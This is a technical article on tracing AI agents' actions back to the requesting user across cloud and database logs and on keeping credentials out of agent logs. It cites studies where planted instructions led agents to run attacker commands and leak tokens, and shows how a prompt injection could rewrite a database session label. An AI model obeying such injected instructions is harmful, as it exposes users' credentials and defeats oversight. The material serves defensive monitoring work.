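3. He used the token identifier again to find the sign-in record. This gave the agent's name, `Agent001`, the template it came from, and the time when it received the token, 20 seconds before the email.

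The same identifiers have different names in each log:

| Log | Token identifier | Request identifier | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange audit log | `UniqueTokenId` | `ClientRequestId` | The message, its recipient, the user and the agent's identifier |
| Graph activity log | `SignInActivityId` | `ClientRequestId` | The exact function, source address and permissions |
| Entra sign-in log | `UniqueTokenIdentifier` | Not used for the match | The agent's name and template, and when it got the token |

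Both identifiers are necessary. An agent can use one token for hundreds of requests, so searching for the token alone would return everything the agent did with it. The request identifier narrows the results to the call that sent this email.

Matching the records by time would have been difficult. The Exchange and Graph records give the token's issue time as 15:21:45, exactly five minutes before the time in the sign-in record. The sign-in record also has a `TimeGenerated` value of 15:28:55, almost two minutes after the email at 15:27:05. An investigator who used that field to look for sign-ins before the email would have missed the right one.

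The Exchange record also includes `SaveToSentItems: false`, so a search of the user's Sent folder would probably have found nothing, even though the audit log recorded the message.

The sign-in log has no field that directly identifies an on-behalf-of token. Graeber inferred it from two values, one showing that the caller was an agent and another showing that the user was not an agent. He had to reproduce each kind of agent sign-in to learn which combination of values appeared in the log.

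None of the three logs contains the user's prompt. To connect them to it, the agent's runtime or gateway has to store the token identifier and the request identifier in its own record. Storing the token identifier is safe because, unlike the token itself, it doesn't give anyone access.

### Where Microsoft's identifiers are missing

Microsoft puts two kinds of identifier in Entra access tokens so that investigators can link records across its logs. One is unique to each token, and the other, a session identifier, is shared by all the tokens that result from one interactive sign-in. Microsoft includes both in its Entra sign-in, Exchange, Graph, Teams and SharePoint logs. It says investigators previously relied on complex joins, "often with limited accuracy".

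The session identifier helps the security team look for everything a thief did after stealing an account. It is too broad to separate Priya's overlapping requests, because both may depend on the same morning sign-in. The identifiers are also missing from some Exchange entries, including some that combine several actions and those that background processes create.

The sign-in log also has limitations. According to Microsoft, it combines automatic sign-ins that differ only in time into one row, which an investigator has to expand to see each sign-in. For applications that run on a server and keep their own secret, the IP address shown may be the one from the original sign-in. The log also omits some sign-ins by Microsoft's own applications, so a Graph entry without a matching sign-in isn't necessarily suspicious.

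In another case in the same series, Graeber examined an agent that added a new secret to the template of other agents. Anyone with that secret could sign in as those agents. The Entra audit log, which records directory changes, had no token identifier, request identifier or IP address for the event, so he matched the event to a Graph entry by the agent's identifier, the time and the kind of change. He warned that such inference is prone to error.

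Graeber's own records seem to contain such an error. The audit entry describes a change to the production template, whose identifier begins with `63c8`. The Graph request changed an application whose identifier begins with `bedd`, which in his other records is the development template. The two entries are 59 seconds apart, so they may well describe two separate changes by the same agent. Graeber doesn't mention the difference. If both logs had included a shared identifier, the mismatch would have been obvious immediately.

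The audit entry also had `notAgentic` in its agent type field and no template identifier, even though an agent made the change. Graeber thinks Microsoft hadn't finished this feature, which was still in public preview. So `notAgentic` doesn't rule out an agent, despite Microsoft's definition of the value.

### Source identity and session names in AWS

CloudTrail is the main resource log on AWS, Amazon's cloud platform. Programs usually access AWS by assuming a role, which gives them temporary credentials with that role's permissions. If every employee's agent uses the same role, CloudTrail can show the role without showing which employee's agent used it.

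AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles* describes a field for this called source identity. The program sets the field when it assumes the role, and nobody can change it during the session. The value stays the same if the program uses that role to assume another. Source identity works much like the login identifier on Linux, except that it can carry over into another AWS account.

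AWS doesn't check whether the value is true, so a company has to control which programs may set it and which values they may use. The field holds at most 64 characters, and Priya's tenant and object identifiers have 36 each, so the pair doesn't fit. The company could store only the object identifier if the role accepts users from a single tenant.

The program also chooses a name for each session. According to AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element*, this name is part of the caller's identifier in later log entries. If the company gives the invoice agent its own role and starts a new session for each request, one entry can name the agent, the request and the person:

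```
"userIdentity": {
  "type": "AssumedRole",
  "arn": "arn:aws:sts::123456789012:assumed-role/InvoiceAgent/del-17",
  "sessionContext": { "sourceIdentity": "c52a..." }
}
```

The program can also attach session tags, which are named values, when it assumes the role. These tags can affect what the program is allowed to do. CloudTrail records them with the request to assume the role, so an investigator may have to match a later action to that request to find its tags.

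For employees who sign in through IAM Identity Center, AWS's service for company accounts, CloudTrail can instead add an `onBehalfOf` field. It contains the user's identifier and its directory, which makes it a better key than a free-form name. Source identity is also missing from CloudTrail when an AWS service itself carries out an action for the user.

### Google Cloud, Kubernetes and shared database connections

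Google Cloud's audit logs record the account that made a request in `principalEmail`. If a program uses Priya's credentials to obtain a short-lived token for a service account, this field contains the service account. A separate field, `serviceAccountDelegationInfo`, lists the identities behind it in order. This is close to a delegation chain, but if the agent platform obtained the token with its own account, the field lists that account instead of Priya's.

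Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, lets an authorized program act as another user, which is called impersonation. Its audit log records the program under `user` and the person under `impersonatedUser`. A gateway with unrestricted permission to impersonate users could act as anyone in the company, so it should take the user's name only from a verified token. Kubernetes normally returns an audit identifier with its response, and the gateway can store it with its own record of the tool call to match that record exactly to the Kubernetes log entry.

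Databases are harder because many applications keep a few connections open and share them among all users. The database checks the password once, when the application opens a connection, and then sees the same account for every query. Some databases let the application attach a label to the session. In PostgreSQL, the tool server could set the label before Priya's query:

```
SET application_name = 'del-17';
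SELECT supplier, amount FROM invoices WHERE status = 'unpaid';
```

An administrator has to configure PostgreSQL to log queries and include this label. The tool server also has to replace the label whenever it reuses the connection. Otherwise, the next employee's query will appear under Priya's request, which is worse than having no label.

The database doesn't verify the label either. The agent writes the database commands, so a prompt injection could make it include a `SET` command that changes the label. The tool server should therefore accept only the kinds of command the task needs, and set the label separately before each one.

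| Resource log | Where the person can appear | Where the agent or request can appear | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS CloudTrail | `sourceIdentity` or `onBehalfOf` | Role, session name or session tags | The company must control who sets source identity |
| Google Cloud audit logs | `serviceAccountDelegationInfo` | `principalEmail` | Omits the person if the platform uses its own credentials |
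| Kubernetes audit log | `impersonatedUser` | `user` | A program with broad permission can name anyone |
| PostgreSQL log | Only through the session label | Session label | Any program with the connection can change it |

Of these, Kubernetes separates the person from the program most clearly. A shared database connection requires the same compromise as a static API key. The gateway's record holds the verified identity, and the label is used only to find the matching query.

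### Fields that mark an agent's actions

Cloud companies have begun to add log fields for agents. In Graeber's May 2026 case, the Exchange record had separate fields for the agent and its template beside the user's address. Those fields solve the borrowed-login problem for email if the agent has its own Entra identity and uses an on-behalf-of token.

When an agent calls an AWS service through one of the MCP servers that AWS operates, the server adds two values to the request. `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true for every such request, and `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` contains the name of the MCP server. Administrators can use these values to block agents from actions that people may perform. An AWS training exercise, *CloudTrail*, shows users how to find `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` in their logs.

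The markers identify the route, not the agent or the person. If Priya's invoice agent and a colleague's travel agent use the same AWS server, the markers will be the same for both. The company needs source identity or another field to tell the agents apart.

Callers can't forge these markers, because AWS adds them itself. A company that runs its own MCP server has to add session tags instead and trust that nobody has changed the server's code. AWS also warns that agents can bypass MCP by running commands directly. Those requests carry neither kind of marker, so a request without one may still have come from an agent.

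The AWS MCP Server also writes a CloudTrail entry for each tool call. According to AWS, this entry contains an exact copy of the request's parameters, which should make it easy to compare with the agent's record. But the tool names may differ. For example, `aws___retrieve_skill` in the agent's software is `retrieve_skill` in CloudTrail, so searching CloudTrail for the longer name can miss the entry.

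The sample entry also contains an MCP session identifier from a 2024 version of the protocol. MCP's 2026 revision removed that identifier, so new systems shouldn't rely on it. If the agent signed in with OAuth, an identifier for the AWS sign-in session can connect its calls to the moment the user authorized the agent.

### Why ordinary logs can't always separate two requests

More fields make matching easier, but they don't necessarily show which request an action belonged to. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) proves that ordinary logs and traces aren't always enough to determine this. Mishra and Sharad both work for Cisco, which owns the log-analysis company Splunk.

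They define a delegation as a lasting grant of authority from a user or service to an agent. Let `E` be the recorded events and `D` the delegations. The relation `R_auth` connects each event to the delegation it belongs to, which is what an investigator wants to know. Ordinary logs contain only the events, their attributes (`attr`), such as the account and time, and the causal links between them (`R_causal`). The process of logging can then be written as a function that leaves `R_auth` out:

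```
F(E, R_causal, attr, D, R_auth) = (E, R_causal, attr)
```

Dividing the same events between two delegations in a different way changes `R_auth` but not the output of `F`. Both divisions produce the same logs, so nobody can tell from the logs which one is correct. With three or more events, the two divisions can differ in which events they group together, as in Priya's case.

Mishra and Sharad also give a counterexample with six actions in Drive, Slack and Confluence, spread over two traces. One possible division gives the first delegation everything in trace A. The other gives it everything the agent did in Drive. Unfortunately, the three Drive actions in their example are exactly the three actions in trace A, so the two divisions are the same. Moving one action to trace B fixes the example:

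```
e1  Drive.read        trace A
e2  Slack.read        trace B
e3  Drive.read        trace B   (trace A in the original)
e4  Confluence.read   trace B
e5  Slack.post        trace B
e6  Drive.write       trace A
```

Dividing by trace now assigns `e1` and `e6` to the first delegation, while dividing by tool also assigns it `e3`. We can't tell from the log which division is right. The mistake doesn't affect the general proof.

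A trace can't establish who authorized an action because it only links actions by cause. If Priya's agent crashes and restarts, its work for one request may be spread over two traces. An agent that combines the work of two users could also put two delegations in one trace. Session identifiers have similar problems, since retries and additional agents can each start new sessions.

The proof is correct but not very surprising, because one of its premises is that the logs don't record which delegation an event belongs to. It also doesn't rule out reliable guesses. If Priya's requests were a week apart, matching events to them by time would probably work. The proof is useful in practice because it shows that better search software can't recover a distinction that no system recorded.

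The assumption also fails for some existing logs. Microsoft's token identifier would separate the log entries if Priya's agent got a new token for each request, but the entries would be ambiguous again if it kept one token for an hour and used it for both. A company can therefore get much of the benefit by having its agents request a separate token for each task.

### Mishra and Sharad's delegation identifier

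Mishra and Sharad propose that a gateway create a delegation identifier when a user gives an agent a task. The gateway ties it to the user's verified account and writes it in every tool-call record. If Priya's invoice agent gives the email to a mail agent, the new grant gets its own identifier and a reference to the earlier one:

```
{
  "time": "2026-10-05T09:14:52.640Z",
  "event_id": "ev-81c9",
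  "delegation_id": "del-17b",
  "delegation_parent_id": "del-17",
  "principal": { "user_id": "c52a..." },
  "agent": { "agent_id": "mail-agent" },
  "tool": { "name": "mail" },
  "action": { "semantic": "share" }
}
```

A search for `del-17` and everything that came from it returns both the query and the email, even if the two agents ran on different machines. The `action` field uses a small common vocabulary (`read`, `write`, `share` and `invoke`), so an investigator can search for outgoing data across several tools without learning each tool's terms.

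As with the person field, the gateway marks a missing delegation as unknown and doesn't rely on labels from the agent. If one delegation identifier appears with two users, the security team should investigate, because someone may have copied it.

An employee could still try to hide a theft by dividing it among many small tasks, for example by having an agent read ten documents under ten delegations and send them under an eleventh. No single delegation would look serious. Mishra and Sharad propose also searching by person, which works because the same user appears in every record.

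The identifier links the gateway's records to each other. It links them to the database's own log only if the database also stores it, perhaps as a session label. A company can modify some services to write records in Mishra and Sharad's common format, but it usually can't make an outside mail provider do this. For outside services, the gateway has to store an identifier that the provider already logs, such as the request identifier in Graeber's case.

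### What their experiment measured

Mishra and Sharad tested three ways to group events without a delegation identifier. The trace method grouped them by trace identifier. The time method used windows of 5 seconds, 30 seconds or 2 minutes, and they reported the result from the best window. The hybrid method combined traces and sessions with time, user, agent and tool, much as security teams do now.

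The main data came from a simulation with 10,000 users and 100,000 agents. It covered three workflows, each run 3,000 times. In one, an agent read from several tools in parallel and then combined the results. In another, several agents passed work to each other. The last involved many failed attempts and retries. Between 10 and 40 percent of users had overlapping delegations, and 60 to 80 percent of events had trace identifiers.

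They measured ambiguity as the number of possible groupings that fit the records. They also measured recall, the share of a delegation's events that a method found:

```
recall = events correctly placed in the group / all events that belong in it
```

The table gives the median ambiguity and the median recall, with the 5th percentile of recall in brackets:

| Workflow | Trace method | Time method | Hybrid method |
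|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel reads | Ambiguity 1; recall 0.06 (0.03) | Ambiguity 169; recall 1 (0.79) | Ambiguity 1,543; recall 1 (1) |
| Several agents | Ambiguity 1; recall 1 (0.50) | Ambiguity 10,856; recall 1 (1) | Ambiguity 107,718; recall 1 (1) |
| Retries | Ambiguity 1; recall 0.04 (0.03) | Ambiguity 130; recall 1 (0.68) | Ambiguity 1,107; recall 1 (1) |

The clearest result is that the trace method failed on parallel reads, where it produced a single grouping but typically found only 6 percent of a delegation's events. A typical delegation in that workflow was split across 35 unconnected groups of events, and one with many retries was split across 55. A method with low ambiguity can therefore still produce the wrong group.

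The text of the paper contradicts the table in two places. Mishra and Sharad write that the trace method reached an ambiguity of 10,856 with several agents, and that the hybrid method's recall fell to 0.79 at the 5th percentile for parallel reads. The table gives both figures for the time method. Other figures for the trace method agree with the table, so a wrong column heading alone doesn't explain the mistake.

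The difference matters for Mishra and Sharad's main argument. If the table is right, the hybrid method found every event at both the median and the 5th percentile in all three workflows, so a delegation identifier could hardly improve on its recall. The identifier's advantage would have to be in precision (the share of events in a group that actually belong there), which they don't report.

A poor method can still have perfect recall. If a method put all four entries from Priya's overlapping requests in both groups, it would have a recall of 1, since it missed nothing, but a precision of only 0.5. The security team still wouldn't know which request involved the bank accounts. The hybrid method's very high ambiguity suggests that something similar may have happened in the simulation, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm it.

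The delegation identifier's recall of 1 is hardly an experimental result, because the gateway wrote the correct delegation into each record and the test compared those records with information from the same gateway. Mishra and Sharad acknowledge that the design ensures perfect recall for calls the gateway handles, but in the simulation it handled only about 80 percent of calls. Counting the others as missed would bring the overall recall closer to 0.8.

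Mishra and Sharad measured the overhead in a smaller test with real tool calls, with 50 runs of each workflow and about 70,000 events. The additional fields increased the average record from 341 to 588 bytes. A company with a million tool calls a day would therefore store an extra 247 megabytes daily before compression, which is cheap. The gateway added a delay of 0.01 milliseconds at the median and 0.29 milliseconds at the 95th percentile, though they acknowledge that delays could be longer on a busy production system.

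They also estimate that typical investigations would need one to three search operations instead of six to fourteen, though the searches took about the same time to run. They counted these operations themselves and didn't run a test with investigators. A more convincing trial would give investigators real company logs with overlapping requests and measure how often they assigned an action to the wrong request.

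## Keeping credentials out of the log

Matching records across systems works best when each record is detailed, but detailed records are also where passwords end up. The arguments of Priya's database query show which columns the agent read. They also contain the connection string, so a gateway that stores the arguments in full also stores the password to the invoice database:

```
{
  "event_id": "ev-81c2",
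  "person": { "object_id": "c52a..." },
  "agent": "invoice-agent",
  "tool": "finance-db/run_query",
  "arguments": {
    "connection": "postgresql://svc-agents:Winter-2026@db.example.com/finance",
    "query": "SELECT supplier, amount FROM invoices WHERE status='unpaid'"
  },
  "outcome": { "status": "success", "rows": 37 }
}
```

The password here is `Winter-2026`, between the account name and the `@` sign.

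### How credentials get into a record

| Part of the record | How a credential gets there |
|---|---|
| Headers | The gateway logs the whole web request, including the `Authorization` header with Priya's token |
| Arguments | The model fills in a connection string or a key |
| Shell commands | The agent starts a program with a key as one of its options |
| URLs | A download link contains a token, so anyone with the link can open the file |
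| Error messages | A database driver quotes the connection string that failed |
| Tool results | A script prints its settings, or the agent opens a file with a password in it |

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), a report from a company that sells tools for finding leaked secrets, describes popular MCP servers whose setup instructions pass a key on the command line, as in `--figma-api-key=YOUR-KEY`. Any log of that command may then contain the key. Examples for Postgres databases put a full connection string, including the password, in a setting named `DATABASE_URI`.

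Tool results can contain secrets that are easy to overlook because nobody typed them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, studied skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can load. One of them, `google-workspace`, had a leftover debugging statement that printed the user's access and refresh tokens. This would be a minor slip on a developer's own screen, but an agent runtime captures printed output and gives it to the model, so the tokens become part of the conversation.

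Once a credential enters the conversation, it can be logged many times, because each new request to the model normally includes the conversation so far. If a company logs complete requests and a script prints a token after the fifth of 40 requests, the token will appear in the remaining 35.

The secret may belong to someone other than the person who asked. GitGuardian reports that about 28 percent of the incidents it tracked came from collaboration and productivity tools, not code repositories. If Priya's agent searches the company chat for an invoice number, the results could include a password that a colleague posted there last year.

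### Why a leaked log undermines attribution

More people can often read a log than can access the system it describes. These readers include engineers, security analysts and staff at the outside company that stores the log. If the log contains the database password, any of them can connect to the invoice database without going through the agent or the gateway.

A leaked access token also weakens the evidence of what Priya and her agent did. Suppose the gateway logs her token and someone copies it before it expires. The finance service will record the thief's call under Priya and the invoice agent, because the token is genuine and identifies both. If forty people could read the log, Priya can reasonably say any of them might have made the call. She can say the same about calls her agent really made while the token was valid.

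A password in a log works until somebody changes it, although a token that expires after ten minutes limits the problem. GitGuardian retested secrets that it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64 percent still worked in January 2026. Deleting the log entry may not help much. In data from Shai-Hulud 2, a malware attack on software developers, GitGuardian found each working secret in roughly eight places on the same machine. A company that finds a password in a log should therefore change it before cleaning the log.

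### Never giving the agent the secret

The strongest protection is to keep the secret away from the agent, so that its requests contain nothing to redact. The agent uses a name for the credential, and another component looks up the real value in a vault, a service that stores secrets and controls who may fetch them. Priya's query would work like this:

1. The model calls the query tool and gives `vault:finance-db-readonly` as the connection.
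2. The gateway checks Priya's token, applies its policy and writes its record.
3. The tool server fetches the password for that name from the vault and connects to the database.
4. The tool server returns the rows without any connection details.

The arguments in the log change to this:

```
"arguments": {
  "connection": "vault:finance-db-readonly",
  "query": "SELECT supplier, amount FROM invoices WHERE status='unpaid'"
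}
```

An investigator can still see which credential the agent used. But if the gateway logged the outgoing call after inserting the password, the log would contain the password.

Keeping credentials out of the agent's shell also protects against theft by the agent, which redaction can't do. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, tested 200 skills that their scanners had flagged as risky. They planted instructions in outside content, and in 48.5 percent of cases the agent ran the attacker's command, almost always in its own command shell. If that shell can read the database password, an attacker could steal it even if the log is perfectly redacted.

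OpenAI (2026) follows a weaker version of this approach with Codex, its coding agent. It stores the login and MCP credentials in the operating system's keyring, a protected store for secrets, rather than in a plain configuration file. GitGuardian's advice that MCP servers request credentials from clients at query time is less convincing. This keeps passwords out of server configuration files, but it sends them through the connection that a gateway may be logging. Having the tool server look up the credentials itself avoids both problems.

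A vault only covers the secrets that a company puts in it, so the log still needs a second layer of protection. Priya might paste a password into her prompt, or the agent might find one in an old email. A poorly written tool server could also return an error message that contains the full connection string, including the password it just fetched.

### Recording only listed fields

An allowlist specifies which fields may enter the log, and the recorder drops everything else. Priya's record becomes:

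```
{
  "event_id": "ev-81c2",
  "person": { "object_id": "c52a..." },
  "agent": "invoice-agent",
  "tool": "finance-db/run_query",
  "operation": "read",
  "target": "finance.invoices",
  "outcome": { "status": "success", "rows": 37 }
}
```

The recorder doesn't copy unlisted arguments, so an unlisted password stays out of the log whatever its format. If a developer later adds an argument called `backup_login`, it also stays out until somebody lists it.

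Solace's audit records have a fixed set of fields that leaves out tool arguments, prompts, model responses, cookies and `Authorization` headers. Each record contains the user's identifier from the verified token, but not the token itself.

The weak point is any listed field that can hold free text. Solace's record of a failed tool call includes an `error` field, and a database error copied there could put the connection string back into the log. A short code such as `db_auth_failed` would be safer. The `target` field has a similar problem if the recorder copies a complete web address into it, because the address may contain a token. According to Anthropic, when Claude Code reports a code repository's address, it removes credentials, query strings (the part after `?`) and fragments (the part after `#`).

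An allowlist also protects only the records it applies to. Solace writes its audit records to the same output as its ordinary operational messages, so a company has to check those messages separately for credentials.

### Redacting by field name

Some companies want the arguments and remove only the values whose names suggest a secret, such as `password`, `token` or `api_key`. This is quick to set up, but it works only if developers choose predictable names. In Priya's record, the field is named `connection`. Three different rules would give these results:

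```
Redact password, secret, token and key:
  "connection": "postgresql://svc-agents:Winter-2026@db.example.com/finance"

Redact connection as well:
  "connection": "[REDACTED]"

Parse the connection string and redact its password:
  "connection": "postgresql://svc-agents:[REDACTED]@db.example.com/finance"
```

The first rule misses the password. The second removes the password but also the account and the database address, which an investigator may need. The third is the best, but somebody has to write a version of it for each format.

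Codex automatically filters the environment variables, the named settings a program receives when it starts, that it passes to programs it launches. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* says the filter removes variables whose names contain KEY, SECRET or TOKEN. The Postgres guides store the connection string in `DATABASE_URI`, which contains none of these words, so the string would probably get through unless an administrator added another pattern.

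Nested JSON is a common reason for failures. Claude Code and Cowork export a call's arguments as one long string that itself contains JSON:

```
"tool_input": "{\"connection\":\"postgresql://svc-agents:Winter-2026@...\",\"query\":\"SELECT ...\"}"
```

A redaction rule that looks for a field named `connection` will miss connection details stored inside the `tool_input` string. Niemi's *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic* describes how the security team at Elastic, a company that sells log-search software, uses that software to parse such strings into a new field, `tool_input_flattened`, so that analysts can search the individual values. The original string stays in the record, so a company that copied this setup and redacted only the new field would still have the password in `tool_input`.

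The same mistake can happen with prompts. Recent versions of Claude Code export a prompt under two names, `prompt` and `prompt_text`, so Anthropic tells companies that filter by name to list both.

### Detecting secrets in the text

A detector ignores field names and searches the text itself. The simplest kind looks for known patterns. Many providers start their keys with a fixed prefix, such as `AKIA` for AWS or `ghp_` for GitHub, and connection strings have a regular structure too. This pattern finds the text between the colon after the account name and the next `@`:

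```
://[^:/]+:([^@]+)@
```

Applied to Priya's record, it gives `postgresql://svc-agents:[REDACTED]@db.example.com/finance`. It also works inside the nested string, because it doesn't need to parse the JSON. But it misses the same password in any of these forms:

```
host=db.example.com user=svc-agents password=Winter-2026
V2ludGVyLTIwMjY=
The login for the invoice database is Winter-2026, please don't share it
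```

The first line is another common format for connection details. The second is the password in Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse. Chen and colleagues found a skill with a client secret encoded this way in its source code. A detector can decode suspicious strings and scan the result, but only if they use an encoding it has been set up to try. The third line is ordinary prose, which has no fixed structure.

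Another method looks for randomness, since software usually generates keys at random. It calculates the entropy of a string, a measure of how evenly the string uses its different characters:

```
H = - Σ p(c) × log2 p(c)
```

Here `p(c)` is the share of the string made up of character `c`. `Winter-2026` has 11 characters, and only the `2` appears twice, so its entropy is about 3.3 bits per character. A SHA-256 hash written as 64 hexadecimal digits typically has about 3.8. A detector with a threshold of 3.5 would therefore leave the password in the log and remove the hash. An audit log may contain many hashes and random-looking identifiers that investigators need, so the company has to exempt the fields that hold them. It also can't rely on entropy to find passwords that people made up.

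Trained models also use the surrounding words to recognize secrets. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a small, freely available model that marks secrets and seven kinds of personal information. It can run on a laptop, so a company doesn't have to send its logs elsewhere for checking.

In a test with short synthetic English examples, the model found 71 percent of secrets when a clue such as "my password is" came immediately before them, 42 percent when the clue came afterwards, and 36 percent without a clue. It rarely marked anything else as a secret. So even a trained model could easily miss `Winter-2026` in a chat message. De Bourcy and colleagues also warn about unfamiliar key formats and secrets split across surrounding syntax, and recommend using the model as one of several layers.

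### Recognizing a credential without storing it

If a record shows only `[REDACTED]` in place of a password, an investigator can't tell whether two calls used the same password. The recorder could store a hash of the password instead, since equal passwords have equal hashes, but hashing is unsafe for anything an attacker can guess.

Suppose Priya's agent uses a six-digit code, and the log contains its plain SHA-256 hash. An attacker with the log can hash all one million possible codes, from `000000` to `999999`, and compare each result with the stored value. This takes an ordinary laptop about a second. A password like `Winter-2026` would take a little longer to guess, but lists of likely passwords include many words followed by a year.

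Claude Code can export a SHA-256 hash of a company's settings, which shows whether two machines follow the same policy. Anthropic leaves the hash out by default because someone could recover a short policy by hashing guesses until one matches.

A keyed hash prevents this by mixing in a secret key, `k`, that is not in the log:

```
fingerprint = HMAC-SHA256(k, credential)
```

HMAC is a standard way to combine a key with a hash function. The same credential and key always produce the same fingerprint, so investigators can match records. An attacker who has only the log can't test guesses at the credential, because computing a guess's fingerprint requires the key. Trying every possible key is infeasible if the key is a random 256-bit value.

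Priya's record could then contain the following, with a shortened, invented fingerprint:

```
"connection": "postgresql://svc-agents:[REDACTED]@db.example.com/finance",
"credential_fp": "k7:91be04d2"
```

The prefix `k7` identifies the key without revealing it. If the company finds the credential `Winter-2026` on a public website, the security team can calculate its fingerprint and search the log for every call that used it. But two records with the same fingerprint don't show that the same person made both calls, because every agent that uses `svc-agents` will have the same fingerprint.

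The key needs careful protection because an attacker who has the log can recover a code in at most a million guesses if they also have the key or can request unlimited fingerprints from the gateway. If the company changes the key every month, the same password will have a new fingerprint each time, so the company has to keep the old keys for as long as investigators may need them. Adding a different random value, or salt, to each hash can't replace the key, because the attacker can usually read the salt and still try a million codes, while investigators can no longer match records.

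When a credential already has its own identifier, logging the identifier is simpler. Solace adds a `credentialID` to the record when a request comes with an API key, and Entra's token identifiers serve the same purpose.

### What an accurate detector still misses

Suppose a company has 1,000,000 records and 1 percent of them contain a credential. Its detector has a recall of 95 percent and a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent, so it wrongly changes one clean record in 200:

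```
records with a credential     1,000,000 × 0.01  =  10,000
found                            10,000 × 0.95  =   9,500
missed                           10,000 × 0.05  =     500
clean records damaged           990,000 × 0.005 =   4,950
precision                9,500 / (9,500 + 4,950) = 66%
```

The log still exposes 500 credentials, and a thief needs only one that works. About a third of the redactions remove something harmless. If only 0.1 percent of the records contained a credential, the same detector would miss 50 credentials and wrongly redact 4,995 harmless records, and its precision would fall to 16 percent. Safeguards that keep credentials from reaching the detector therefore lower its precision, even though the detector itself is no worse.

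If a supplier hid an instruction in Base64, a credential detector might mistake it for a key and delete the best evidence of the attack. Storing the length and keyed hash of the deleted text would at least let an investigator check whether a suspicious document contained the same text.

Measured results vary widely. The last column of this table applies each recall figure to the 10,000 affected records above:

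| Detector | Test | Precision | Recall | Missed out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | Source code | 75.0% | 96.5% | 350 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | Short text without a clue | 100% | 36.1% | 6,390 |
| SecretSifter | Web applications | 86.3% | 77.8% | 2,220 |
| Titus | Web applications | 78.4% | 20.6% | 7,940 |

The source-code test used CredData, a benchmark with about 19.5 million lines in 11,408 files, according to *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (2025). The model's recall of 96.5 percent includes partial credit for finding part of a password, because De Bourcy and colleagues counted text tokens. When they required exact boundaries, the combined score for precision and recall (F1) fell from 0.84 to 0.62. Some of those errors are harmless, such as removing an extra quotation mark, but others could leave the end of a password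 in the log.

The web-application figures come from *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026), which compared nine scanners. SecretSifter, the paper's own tool, had the best combined score. Another scanner, SecretFinder, produced 1,402 false positives on the same test set. The language model Claude Opus 4.7 had 85.6 percent recall, but it had helped compile the list of correct answers, so the paper rightly reports this as a reference figure rather than a competing result.

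None of these tests used tool-call logs, which mix code, prose, commands and nested JSON, so a company should run its own test. It can put a different fake password in each part of a tool call, then search every log for all of them. Chen and colleagues similarly gave each skill mock credentials containing a unique marker, which let them trace a leak to its source.

### How often agents leak credentials

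Two studies of agent skills report very different figures for credentials in printed output. Chen and colleagues examined 17,022 skills from the SkillsMP marketplace and found 520 that leaked credentials, including 83 that were deliberately malicious. Among the accidental cases, logs, debugging output and similar exposures accounted for 1,007 of 1,371 issues (73.5 percent) and affected 352 skills, about one in 48 of those examined. Another 77 skills passed credentials through command-line arguments, process parameters or URLs.

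Li and colleagues examined all 48,682 skills on another marketplace, ClawHub. Their scanner flagged 433 skills that seemed to print a credential, but when they read the code, they found that only 22 printed a real one. The scanner's precision was therefore 5.1 percent, and the 22 confirmed skills were about one in 2,200 of all those on ClawHub.

Different definitions probably explain part of the gap. Li and colleagues counted a case only if a real secret reached the output, and excluded variable names and partly hidden values. Chen and colleagues ran the skills with fake credentials, and also counted skills that leaked only after a malicious instruction in outside content. Their category was also broader and included responses from other services. The marketplaces may also differ in quality. Li and colleagues' figure is the better estimate of how many skills print a real secret in their published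 code, though their scanner could have missed some. Chen and colleagues' figure is more useful for understanding what happens under attack. Neither figure measures the share of tool-call records that contain a credential.

GitGuardian found 24,008 unique secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub in 2025 and confirmed that 2,117 of them (8.8 percent) worked. Others may have worked too, because GitGuardian can't test every kind of credential. An agent that reads such a file or starts a server from it can copy the secret into a log.

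GitGuardian also reports that 3.2 percent of the code changes developers made with Claude Code in 2025 exposed a credential, compared with 1.5 percent of all public changes. That average is higher than any of its monthly figures, which peak in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 changes, or 3.1 percent. This is impossible unless the counting methods differ. By December the rate had fallen to 13 per 1,000, about the same as for changes made without Claude Code, so the yearly average alone gives an outdated impression.

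### What products record by default

| Product | Prompts | Tool arguments | Tool results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Only the length | Off | Only size and success |
| Cowork | Included | Included | Size, success and error messages |
| Codex logs | Redacted | Included | Included, at least in part |
| Codex traces | Removed | Removed | Summaries only |
| Solace audit records | Excluded | Excluded | Success, duration and error messages |

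Claude Code, Cowork and Codex send these records to a company's log system only after someone sets up the export, while Solace's audit log is on by default.

Claude Code has a separate switch for each kind of content:

- `OTEL_LOG_USER_PROMPTS` adds the prompts. It also adds the model's responses, unless the company sets `OTEL_LOG_ASSISTANT_RESPONSES` to 0.
- `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` adds arguments, commands, error messages and the real names of tools.
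- `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_CONTENT` adds file contents and tool output to traces.
- `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES` adds complete requests and responses, including the conversation history.

The last switch is the most dangerous, since it exposes nearly everything the others do. The second is the hardest to decide on, because it adds the names of tools on a company's own MCP servers to the log, but also the connection string. When it is off, calls to those servers all appear as `mcp_tool`, so Priya's query and her email would look alike. Anthropic warns that arguments may contain sensitive values and leaves the filtering to the company.

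Claude Code puts the names of MCP tools in `tool_parameters` and their arguments in `tool_input`, so a company can turn on detailed logging and delete `tool_input` before storage to keep only the names. This doesn't work for shell commands, because their `tool_parameters` field contains the whole command, however long.

Cowork has no such switches. Once an administrator configures the export, it always includes prompts and arguments, and Anthropic again leaves redaction to the company's log system. This helps investigators, but it is a poor default for secrets because entering an address for the logs is enough to start collecting everything in them. The company should therefore have its redaction filter in place before the first record arrives.

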